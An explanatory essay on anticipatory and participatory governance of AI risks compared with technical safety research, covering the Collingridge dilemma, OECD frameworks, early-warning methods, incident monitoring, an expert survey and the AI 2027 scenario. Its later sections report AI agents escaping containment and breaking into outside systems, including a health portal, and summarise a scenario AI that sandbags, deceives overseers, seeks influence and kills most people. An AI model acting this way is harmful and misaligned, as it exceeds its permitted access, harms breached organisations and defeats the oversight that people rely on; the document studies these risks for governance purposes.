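# Anticipatory and stakeholder-based governance of AI risks, and how it differs from technical safety research

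## What anticipatory governance, participation and technical safety research are

Anticipatory governance means managing an emerging technology through foresight, participation and adaptable rules while people can still steer it. Scholars developed the idea for nanotechnology in the 2000s, and international bodies now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems themselves safe by training, testing and monitoring them and by studying their inner workings.

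Suppose a company is about to release a language model, and its staff suspect that the model could help someone with no laboratory training make a biological weapon. A technical researcher would first measure the danger by recruiting novices, giving half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and comparing how far each group gets with harmless stand-in tasks. If the model helps, the researcher can remove dangerous material from its training data, train it to refuse certain requests, and build a second program that monitors conversations and blocks the most dangerous ones. Colleagues then try to break these defences.

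A governance designer considering the same model would ask how much help to a novice is too much, and who sets that limit. They would also ask whether the company judges its own test results, who decides when the safety team wants a delay and the sales team does not, and whether anyone outside the company can overrule that decision. The designer might propose a capability threshold (a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt), a duty to report test results to a public authority, and checks on orders by firms that sell synthetic DNA. They would also want to hear from people outside the company, such as hospital planners who would have to handle an outbreak and biologists whose ordinary work would suffer if the model refused too many requests. Applying the threshold would require both the researcher's test and someone with the authority to act on a bad result.

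### The Collingridge dilemma

Both people in this example face a timing problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed its design and use without much trouble, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. The same problem arises in the biological case. Before release, the company can withhold the model, but its only evidence comes from trials on stand-in tasks. If it publishes the model for anyone to download and somebody misuses it, the company will have much better evidence but no way to recall the copies.

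Writers on technology policy constantly cite this dilemma but, according to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), seldom read on to Collingridge's recommendations. He put little faith in better forecasts. He advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and keeping several technical options available so that no society depends on one. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can know that cost beforehand, he favoured options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the choice turns out badly.

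Collingridge also argued that long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure make a technology hard to correct. He found all four in nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Competition makes correction harder still when rivals take one path for granted and compete only to move faster along it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has the capital spending, the infrastructure and the competition. On Collingridge's reasoning, that is a warning sign whatever one believes about any particular harm.

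### Guston's account and its ancestry

David Guston of Arizona State University gave the most widely used definition of anticipatory governance in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014). He called it "a broad-based capacity extended through society" that draws on many kinds of information to manage new science-based technologies "while such management is still possible". In the final clause, Guston is replying to Collingridge. By "capacity", he meant an ability that laboratories, public agencies and citizens build up and practise beforehand.

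Anticipatory governance has three parts. Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to prepare for them rather than predict one. Engagement brings members of the public into the discussion of a technology while its design is still open. Integration places social scientists inside scientific and engineering projects, so that questions about consequences come up while they can still affect the research.

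Anticipatory and participatory governance grew out of technology assessment, the practice of advising lawmakers on the likely effects of a technology. Stilgoe and Guston's *Responsible research and innovation* traces this practice to the US Technology Assessment Act of 1972, which gave Congress its own assessment office. In 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to draw up their own safety guidelines for genetic modification. They concentrated on keeping altered organisms inside the laboratory and set aside questions of political economy. Critics say this left both scientists and policymakers unprepared for later disputes over industrial biotechnology. The episode is a caution for AI because scientists still cite Asilomar as proof that a research community can manage its own risks.

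Later scholars proposed assessing a technology while engineers are still building it, through "constructive" technology assessment in the 1990s and "real-time" assessment in 2002. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2001, made responsible development one of its four strategic goals, and anticipatory governance took shape around that programme. Responsible innovation, a broader movement that the European Commission wrote into its research funding, builds on the same capacities and also calls for institutions to respond to what they learn. Stilgoe and Guston note that European officials also wanted to avoid another surprise like the public's rejection of genetically modified crops.

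In his article, Guston also answers critics of the nanotechnology work. Some doubted that "nanotechnology" was distinct enough to govern, some pointed out that the public knew almost nothing about it, and others thought that scholars who worked so closely with scientists would come to share their hubris. The objection about public knowledge is much weaker for AI, because a great many people use it, but the one about closeness is stronger, because much of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies.

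### The OECD framework

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, turned the academic idea into advice for governments. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) has five elements, and Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, matched each of them to existing work on AI:

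- Guiding values, which developers and governments should build into a technology throughout its development. The AI example is the OECD's own AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024.
- Strategic intelligence, which covers both monitoring and foresight. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses machine learning to find and classify reports of AI harms in the world's media.
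- Stakeholder engagement. The OECD held a public consultation on how to classify AI systems by their possible effects on people and the planet.
- Agile regulation, meaning rules that regulators can try out and revise. Norway's data protection authority opened a "sandbox" in 2020, a supervised setting for AI projects that use personal data.
- International co-operation. In 2024 the OECD joined forces with the Global Partnership on AI, which pools experts from many countries and sectors.

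Four of these five examples are the OECD's own activities, and Perset and colleagues mostly describe what each does, with little on whether it has changed anyone's conduct. They acknowledge that the incidents monitor covers only what journalists report, so its record is probably incomplete. The OECD version also differs in emphasis from Guston's. He wanted to influence the daily work of scientists and engineers, and the OECD version keeps that aim mainly in its advice about building in values. The framework is general enough to apply to other fields, and the OECD's *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology* (2026) applies the same five elements to the biological half of the opening example.

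### From calculating the future to imagining it

The term "anticipatory governance" refers to several different activities. Muiderman's *Four approaches to anticipatory governance* sorts the academic literature by what writers believe can be known about the future. Some writers estimate which futures are probable and plan to reduce the risks. In the biological example, they would estimate how likely a novice is to succeed with the model's help and look for a policy that lowers that likelihood. Others, including Guston, think the future is too uncertain to assign probabilities, so they would prepare hospitals, regulators and developers for several plausible outcomes without ranking them.

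A third group wants people to imagine desirable futures together and then bring them about, which might mean asking residents what they want from biotechnology. The remaining writers study how pictures of the future influence the present. They would ask who gains when a company warns that its own product is dangerous, and which policies the warning makes easier to pass. These differences matter in practice because a panel of forecasters and a public workshop may both be called foresight, although the forecasters can work without any contact with the public.

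The philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejects much of this enterprise. In Stilgoe and Guston's summary, he holds that people today cannot see into a world that will differ from theirs, that they paternalistically project their own concerns onto it, and that anticipation works for easy extrapolations but fails at real breaks with the past. Defenders reply that anticipation gives decision-makers a sense of direction without claiming to predict. Cynthia Selin, one of these defenders, also expects future generations to condemn neglect sooner than paternalism. The first reply answers the charge of false prediction but is weaker on breaks with the past, since a group that has rehearsed only variations on the present will have little to draw on when something else happens. Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions is more useful in such cases because it does not require anyone to have foreseen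 them.

If anticipation is not prediction, accuracy is a poor way to judge it. In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) point out that when a team foresees a harm and acts to prevent it, the forecast can turn out wrong because the work succeeded. They would judge a team by how it went about anticipating harms, whether it acted on what it found, and what it had prepared in case harm occurred anyway.

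### Why people should take part

Daniel Fiorino, who worked on policy at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave the three standard reasons for public participation. The first is that people in a democracy have a right to a say in decisions that expose them to risk. The second is that participation improves decisions, because lay people notice things that experts miss. The third is that it builds trust and makes decisions easier to carry out.

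Katzman and colleagues use an imagined case to support the claim about better decisions. A government department gives military veterans a chatbot to use while they wait for a mental-health appointment. Engineers would test the chatbot for bad replies, but no test of the software would reveal that officials would cite heavy use of it as grounds for cutting in-person services. A wider group that included veterans and social scientists might also foresee that risk.

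A consultation can satisfy one of the three reasons for participation without satisfying the others. An organisation that mainly wants acceptance may count a consultation as a success when protest dies down, even if the plan has not changed. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who run participation in environmental policy and found that the dominant reasons were smooth delivery and legal obligation. Acceptance also differs from legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when the people bound by it have reason to accept it even if they disagree with it. Good publicity can win acceptance for a decision without making it legitimate. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989) had already described the resulting "participatory dilemma", in which people expect more influence over decisions about risk than institutions give them.

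### Who takes part, and with how much power

A stakeholder is a person or organisation with an interest in a decision, whether or not they have any power over it. Perset and colleagues include suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, the people who build and run AI systems, users, and others whom the systems affect. Both a chip manufacturer and a job applicant rejected by a hiring program are therefore stakeholders. The affected public is a narrower category, meaning the people who will live with the consequences, many of whom belong to no organisation and may not know that anyone is making a decision. For a biological weapon, that is nearly everyone. An event can be full of stakeholders and include members of the affected public only by accident. Collingridge wanted affected groups to share power, but Genus and Stirling observe that he never explained how to identify them in advance.

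Whether people attended a participation exercise is a poor guide to how much they influenced the result. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of participation, from product design to democratic theory, and arranges its findings on a four-level scale. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) gives each level a working definition, and the middle column below draws on these definitions.

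| Level of participation | What participants can do | In the biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted | Rank or comment on options that the organisers wrote | A developer shows biologists three policies for refusing requests and asks which they prefer |
| Included | Alter the organisers' options or give feedback that can change the outcome | The biologists send back changes, and the developer revises the policies |
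| Collaborating | Help to create the options, with less authority than the organisers | Biologists and developer draft a policy together, and the developer keeps the last word |
| Owning the decision | Shape the whole process and hold authority over the outcome, at least as equal partners | A panel of biologists and health officials sets the policy, and the developer must follow it |

Consultation, the lowest level of participation, is the most common. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on participatory AI, interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them, and concluded that most projects consult people on particular details but do not let them make the main design choices. The interviewees often wanted to go further but ran out of time or money. Some projects used proxies, including algorithms, in place of the people concerned. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing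 papers that used scenarios to explore new technologies. Consultation was again the most common level, with 21 papers, and experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of them. Both reviews cover academic projects, so they do not establish how companies and governments behave, though organisations with more at stake seem unlikely to give participants more control.

The OECD's scale runs from informing people to consulting them to collaborating with them. It includes shared decisions but has no step at which participants make the decision on their own. Perset and colleagues do insist that governments should consult citizens only when their views can have influence.

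The level of participation also has to be read together with what is "on the table", as Delgado and colleagues put it. Biologists might have full control over the wording of a refusal message but none over the release date. The form of an exercise can also limit the options without anyone saying so. For example, people asked to rank policies in a poll can't choose a policy that isn't listed. Methods that give people time to hear evidence and argue allow them to change their minds and sometimes to reject the list, but these methods reach far fewer people.

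### Technical safety research

Technical safety research is work on the AI system itself. Alignment, its best-known branch, tries to make a system's behaviour and goals match a stated target, such as its developer's intentions or a written set of principles. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, including things its developer would prefer it could not. Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model to explain its behaviour. Other researchers build monitors and defences against misuse. Misuse is a somewhat different problem from alignment, because a model that gives an attacker good instructions may be doing exactly what its user asked. Whether that is an alignment failure depends on whose wishes the target includes, and researchers cannot determine whose wishes it should include by measuring the model.

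The two fields overlap. Perset and colleagues list research on alignment, capability evaluations and interpretability among the policies that governments should consider funding, so on their account good governance would produce technical work. Katzman and colleagues argue that technical researchers, when they do consider consequences, tend to look for harms caused by system errors and overlook wider social effects. The biological example is an easy case because almost everyone agrees on what would count as harm, whereas people would first have to debate that for the veterans' chatbot.

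### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to an expert survey, a company board, a citizens' assembly and a laboratory's research programme: who took part, what power the result had, and what changed. The first includes who chose the participants and which affected people were absent. The second is about whether the result bound anyone or the organiser could ignore it. The third is the hardest to answer, because a company may adopt a recommendation it had already decided on, and it may be unclear whether a harm that didn't occur was prevented or was never going to happen. The best evidence is a rule, a design or a release date that differs from the earlier plan, together with some record of why the people in charge changed it.

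## Warning signs, incident records and expert surveys

The Collingridge dilemma would be easier to manage if people learned about a technology's effects earlier. Some researchers look for technical advances that tend to precede larger changes. The OECD and others record harm that AI has already caused, partly in the hope that small accidents will help people anticipate large ones. Survey researchers ask experts which policies they want and which they expect.

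### Artificial canaries

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed identifying milestones in AI research that could give early warning of harm, as canaries once warned coal miners of bad air. They were dissatisfied with surveys that ask experts when machines will reach some level of ability, because the answers vary widely and the questions are often ambiguous. Predicted dates also don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds, and they give governments nothing to watch for in the meantime.

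Cremer and Whittlestone's method begins with an event that somebody already cares about. In an invented example, the event could be a national agency handing its decisions on disability benefits to an AI system. The organisers first ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and ask psychologists which human abilities machines still lack. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine-learning researchers to name the milestones on the way to a distant goal, since that lies outside their expertise. The organisers instead turn each limit into a milestone themselves.

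Next, the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows further progress on the second. They can draw separate graphs and merge them in discussion, or work on one together and vote where they disagree. For the benefits agency, the graph might have six milestones and eight arrows.

| Milestone | Arrows lead to | Outgoing arrows |
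|---|---|---|
| A. Read scanned forms and handwritten letters | D | 1 |
| B. Keep an accurate record of one case over many months | C, D, E | 3 |
| C. Apply the benefit rules to the facts of a case | F | 1 |
| D. Notice missing or contradictory evidence | F | 1 |
| E. Interview a claimant by telephone | F | 1 |
| F. Decide a disputed claim and give reasons | The event | 1 |

B is the canary because it has three outgoing arrows and every other milestone has one. Once a system can keep track of a case for months, three more abilities come within reach, and they in turn bring the decision itself within reach. Cremer and Whittlestone also count a bottleneck as a canary, meaning a milestone that controls access to something important and cannot be bypassed. F is a bottleneck here, but it gives little warning, because by the time a system can do F the agency may be about to sign the contract.

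Cremer and Whittlestone suggest taking the warning to a participatory technology assessment, in which members of the public learn about a technology and debate it. In the example, claimants, caseworkers and appeal judges could meet as soon as a system reaches B. They would have a definite subject to discuss, and they might ask for a right to a human hearing while the agency is still writing its requirements. The method does not oblige the agency to agree, whereas developers have promised to act on the warning signs in their own safety frameworks, which are capability thresholds.

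Small changes to the graph can alter the result. If the experts decided that applying the rules (C) depends on reading the forms (A) rather than on keeping the record (B), one arrow would move, A and B would have two arrows each, and no single canary would stand out. Cremer and Whittlestone expect such maps to need revision. They also favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, because watching a few irrelevant milestones does less harm than missing an important one.

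### How the published canaries have aged

Cremer and Whittlestone sketched two illustrations of the method themselves, without a full expert panel. In the first, on election manipulation, they would interview people who run online influence campaigns about what still holds them back. One plausible answer at the time was that social-media bots conversed badly, so their targets noticed and left. Specialists in machine learning, child language and evolutionary biology would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested sentiment analysis, the ability to detect feeling in a text, as a possible canary.

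The second sketch is about AI that performs as well as an average adult on the main mental abilities that paid work requires. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts, in fields from computer science to neuroscience, about what prevented machine learning from getting there. The two authors turned the answers into milestones, drew the arrows themselves and found three candidate canaries:

- Variable binding and disentangled representations, which let a system separate an input into abstract parts and recombine them. The authors thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depended on this.
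- Flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and re-use knowledge. They expected it to open the way to continual learning.
- Positing unobservables, which means using concepts that a scene does not show, such as number or intention.

AI has since passed several of the milestones on these maps. Language models routinely perform sentiment analysis and hold long, fluent conversations, so the bottleneck in the election example no longer exists. This does not show that bots now swing elections, because better language removes only one of the obstacles, and researchers still disputed whether earlier campaigns of this kind had worked when Cremer and Whittlestone wrote. On the second map, AI systems have clearly reached the milestones for grammar and mathematical reasoning, and they now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Flexible memory is harder to judge. Many systems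 keep notes from one conversation to the next, but it is less clear that they learn continually in the sense Cremer and Whittlestone meant. Models also often discuss people's intentions, though a fluent answer is weak evidence about how they interpret a scene.

Variable binding is the most instructive case because it concerns how a system works internally. Either AI systems acquired it at some point without anyone raising an alarm, or the map was wrong to show that mathematical reasoning depends on it. In both cases, the candidate at the root of the map gave no usable warning. A canary needs a test that outsiders can run, and such a test is easier to devise for a task, such as keeping a case record, than for a kind of internal representation.

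Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged other weaknesses. A canary helps only if some time passes between it and the milestones that follow, and they accepted that the rest could sometimes come very quickly. They also worried that a good map of what AI lacks would give its developers a research plan. They judged that the benefits of public debate would probably outweigh this risk, but they had no trial of the method to support that judgement. Citizens also come in late, discussing the graph after someone else has chosen the event and experts have drawn it. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested that affected people might help choose which events to worry about, which would give them influence at the stage where it matters most.

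### The OECD's incident monitor

Incident monitoring starts from harm that has already happened. The OECD launched its AI Incidents Monitor at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2023. Perset and colleagues describe its purpose as tracking events as they occur and detecting weak signals, which are early, ambiguous hints of a larger change.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The monitor draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups each day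 concern AI. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

The models then classify each article, and the entry takes the majority label. If an "incident" has three articles and two of them describe only possible harm, the label changes to "hazard". Another model writes the summary and compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones, so that one event doesn't appear twice. The software runs daily on news that is one to four days old. All the models come from OpenAI, and the OECD does not independently check the articles.

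The methodology page for the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives two different figures for new entries, about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The larger one looks right. The monitor showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when the newest was from 10 November 2026, and about 19,533 when the newest was from 1 December, an increase of roughly 28 a day.

A total like this is a poor measure of harm. The entries for 1 December include both an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations and fake photographs that started a dating rumour about two South Korean actors. The hazards include a former OpenAI researcher's warning about falling asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. The separate AI Incident Database had reached only number 1707 when it listed an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian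 health portal in 2026, so the choice of what to count changes the total more than tenfold.

The monitor is better evidence of what journalists notice. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses it this way, sorting the entries into 14 themes and tracking how coverage shifts between them. It also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though their number seems to have grown. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports submitted by the public, which would make the monitor less dependent on the press.

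The monitor did contain one relevant warning before the events of 2026. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) recorded OpenAI's own statement as a hazard in December 2025, but the concern was that people would misuse the models to attack computer systems. Within months, OpenAI's own agents were breaking into other organisations' systems during the company's internal work.

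### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. From 11 to 13 July 2026, an OpenAI agent that had escaped its testing environment attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The OECD monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), is dated 25 July.

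Other OpenAI agents had been taking over a German programming wiki since mid-May, but the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) dates from 6 September, after outside researchers had published the evidence. The monitor's software needs only a few days to log an incident once it is in the news, so nearly all of the almost four-month delay came before any journalist had the story. OpenAI had known for weeks and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, said it had kept quiet because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The company conceded that it needed standards for when to report such incidents.

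In November, the Australian government tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament that document the Australian case almost hour by hour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

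| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
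| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done. It then had a record of the breach for at least another 29 days without telling the victim. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the message to its own senior officials. A duty to report promptly would have shortened the second delay. The first called for better monitoring of agents, which is technical work, and the third called for a contact point that somebody watches at night.

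OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no sign that patient records or personal information had been accessed. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still said disclosure had taken "way too long". Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that he raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The warning had an effect only after officials received it. The government then also set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and gained a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

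By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 9 September, when OpenAI had given details only of the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) had found from outside data that the agents had reached more sites than people previously believed. The later count still depends on OpenAI's own logs and its own judgment of what deserves mention. It also can't support a comparison with other developers, because a company that searches billions of old runs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches.

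OpenAI was also drafting a voluntary framework for such reports. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events and that he would prefer to expand the laws. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already proposed what reports should contain and which records developers should keep for investigators, including the tools an agent used and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked. Records of written reasoning may be becoming less useful, since OpenAI found that its Astra model's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

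### A Policy Delphi on European AI rules

A reporting duty is of little use if no authority has the staff to enforce it. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which European experts reached a similar view of AI law in general. The survey used a version of the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same kind of questionnaire several times without knowing who else is on the panel. Between rounds, the organisers report the group's answers, and each expert can revise their own. The aim is a consensus that doesn't depend on anyone's rank or force of personality. A Policy Delphi instead sets out the experts' disagreements and the reasons behind them, which suits questions with no single correct answer.

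The researchers tested their questions at a roundtable in Brussels, and in April 2024 they invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and the European Union's institutions to take part. They received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second, from 29 people in all, 12 of whom answered both rounds. Nearly all the responses came from academics, policymakers and people from think tanks and non-governmental organisations. Three came from industry, two in the first round and one in the second, each from a different person.

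In the first round, respondents rated how desirable and how probable various developments were, from 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or very likely). The average ratings for five of these developments were as follows.

| Development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties or international bodies provide robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
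| The EU sets up new forms of participation, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public digital infrastructure, open-source systems and shared data become central to the EU's success | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe limits on larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap and conclude that the experts saw the most desirable policies as the most improbable. The gap is real within this panel, but that conclusion is a little too strong. The experts gave the lowest probability to severe limits on large models, which they also found the least desirable of the five policies. They were also close to undecided about citizen panels, with an average of 2.82 where 3 is neutral. With 22 answers and this much variation,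 the margin of error would be about half a point either way even if the experts were a random sample.

The experts supported citizen participation but ranked it last of five priorities for AI governance, behind transparency and fairness, the regulation of computing power, the safety of advanced models and action against concentrated power. The average ranks were close, however, and several respondents said the ranking questions were hard to answer. One argued that it was more important to define "governance mechanisms in which those participations could feed into", a concern about power that recurs in the literature on consultation. Another Delphi study, by Stahl and colleagues in 2023, found citizens' juries among the least supported ways of governing AI, so the favourable rating of participation in the European survey may depend on who was on the panel.

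In the second round, the experts rated the importance of measures to keep the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changes. Sufficient resources for the authorities that enforce it scored 4.44 out of 5, ahead of the power to update the rules (3.94). A definition of AI that does not depend on any particular technology scored 3.61. Regulatory sandboxes came last at 3.39, which is somewhat at odds with the OECD's recommendation to use them. The experts rejected reliance on industry self-regulation, with an average agreement of 1.95.

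Ojanen and colleagues conclude from these answers that a law's durability depends more on enforcement and political commitment than on its wording. They cite a study of European telecommunications law that reached the same conclusion, and their respondents complained that authorities had enforced the EU's data protection law weakly. The conclusion is plausible, but the survey is fairly weak evidence for it, because respondents could call resources important without saying what they would give up to pay for more inspectors. Respondents also disagreed about how much the definition matters. A third of the 18 people who answered gave it the top score, while about a tenth thought it did not matter at all.

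A panel of 29 cannot represent European experts, let alone Europeans in general, and it included no ordinary citizens. Six in seven of those invited did not take part, and people with strong views about regulation may have been more likely to answer. The researchers acknowledge that a panel with more company staff might have rated self-regulation higher. They also departed from the usual Delphi procedure by admitting new people to the second round and giving only a general account of the first. Participants could not revise their earlier answers after seeing the group's full results, so the exercise was closer to two linked surveys than to a standard Delphi study. Its results were not binding. The written comments are probably its most useful product, because an official can weigh an argument on its merits however few people made it.

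Other organisers bring experts together to talk. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) describes two workshops in which 19 practitioners looked for weak signals in how people share and use data, and could challenge one another's claims on the spot. One participant described a navigation app in Taiwan that worked out the timing of traffic lights from drivers' movements, although the government had never released that data. Zable and Verhulst admit that people in a room may defer to the highest-status person, a problem that Delphi's anonymity reduces.

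They also kept only the signals that came up in both workshops and from several kinds of institution. This filters out individual preoccupations, but it would also remove a danger that only one organisation has seen. Between 12 August and 10 September, for example, OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach, but Services Australia had heard nothing about it.

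## The AI 2027 and Europe 2031 scenarios

Canaries, incident records and expert surveys give decision-makers separate facts about where AI is heading. Scenarios connect such facts into a story in which one event leads to the next. The best-known scenario about advanced AI is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. In it, a race between the United States and China may end with the death of nearly everyone. *AI 2027* inspired *Europe 2031*, by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026), in which Europe loses its influence over AI and then over its own affairs.

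### Building AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They worked forwards from 2025, one period at a time, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. For 2025 and 2026 they relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One of these trends came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and measures coding tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that.

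Trend lines do little to predict how a president would react to a crisis, so the project used tabletop exercises, in which a small group acts out events as they unfold. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, each session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. It starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms its best programmers and China has stolen the model. About 25 sessions informed the text. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. More than 100 people also commented on drafts, including Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI methods.

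### From automated research to loss of control

AI 2027 follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses its own models to speed up AI research. It measures the effect with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, the company achieves in one week what would have taken a week and a half without AI. The multiplier climbs from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. It applies only to progress in algorithms, which accounts for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes total progress (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as fast as usual, which AI 2027 rounds to about 5.

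In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals an OpenBrain model in February 2027. That autumn, China's leading developer is still only about two months behind, so OpenBrain and the White House are afraid to pause. By then OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI that does research better than any human. Its training rewarded answers that looked honest, because the graders could check honesty only in a few technical areas. Agent-4 has come to pursue its own influence as well as success at its tasks, and it plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Researchers have some clues. For example, Agent-4's alignment work improves when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been holding back. But some of the company's detectors also raise false alarms, and the evidence remains inconclusive. Someone leaks a memo to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide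 whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story splits at this point. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, senior officials come to depend on that system's advice, and in 2030 a later AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Outside experts join the company and help catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain replaces it with models whose reasoning people can read. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and they recommend neither as a plan.

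OpenBrain's later models reason in long strings of numbers that humans cannot interpret. AI 2027 concedes that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English, people would notice bad aims much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

### The record so far

The title misled some readers about the date. At publication, the authors' view was roughly that 2027 was the most likely single year for a breakthrough, but that most of the probability lay in later years. In November 2025, they added a note explaining this. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. Their forecasts moved later during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early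 2030s.

That month, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The first five rows of the table come from that paper. The last four compare political predictions with events in 2026.

| Prediction | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | Mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
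| AI handles longer coding tasks | During 2025 | Growth ran at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model, or 0.66 times that of the curve they first published |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | Late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | The lead among US companies was 0–2 months |
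| China begins to nationalise its AI research | Mid-2026 | Chinese companies were still releasing rival models in late 2026 |
| The US military quietly expands its contracts with the leading company | Late 2026 | The Pentagon fell out publicly with Anthropic in February 2026 |
| A company withholds its best model, citing its dangers | January 2027 | Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026 |
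| US officials discuss nationalising the leading company | February 2027 | Officials reportedly discussed buying stakes in AI companies by June 2026 |

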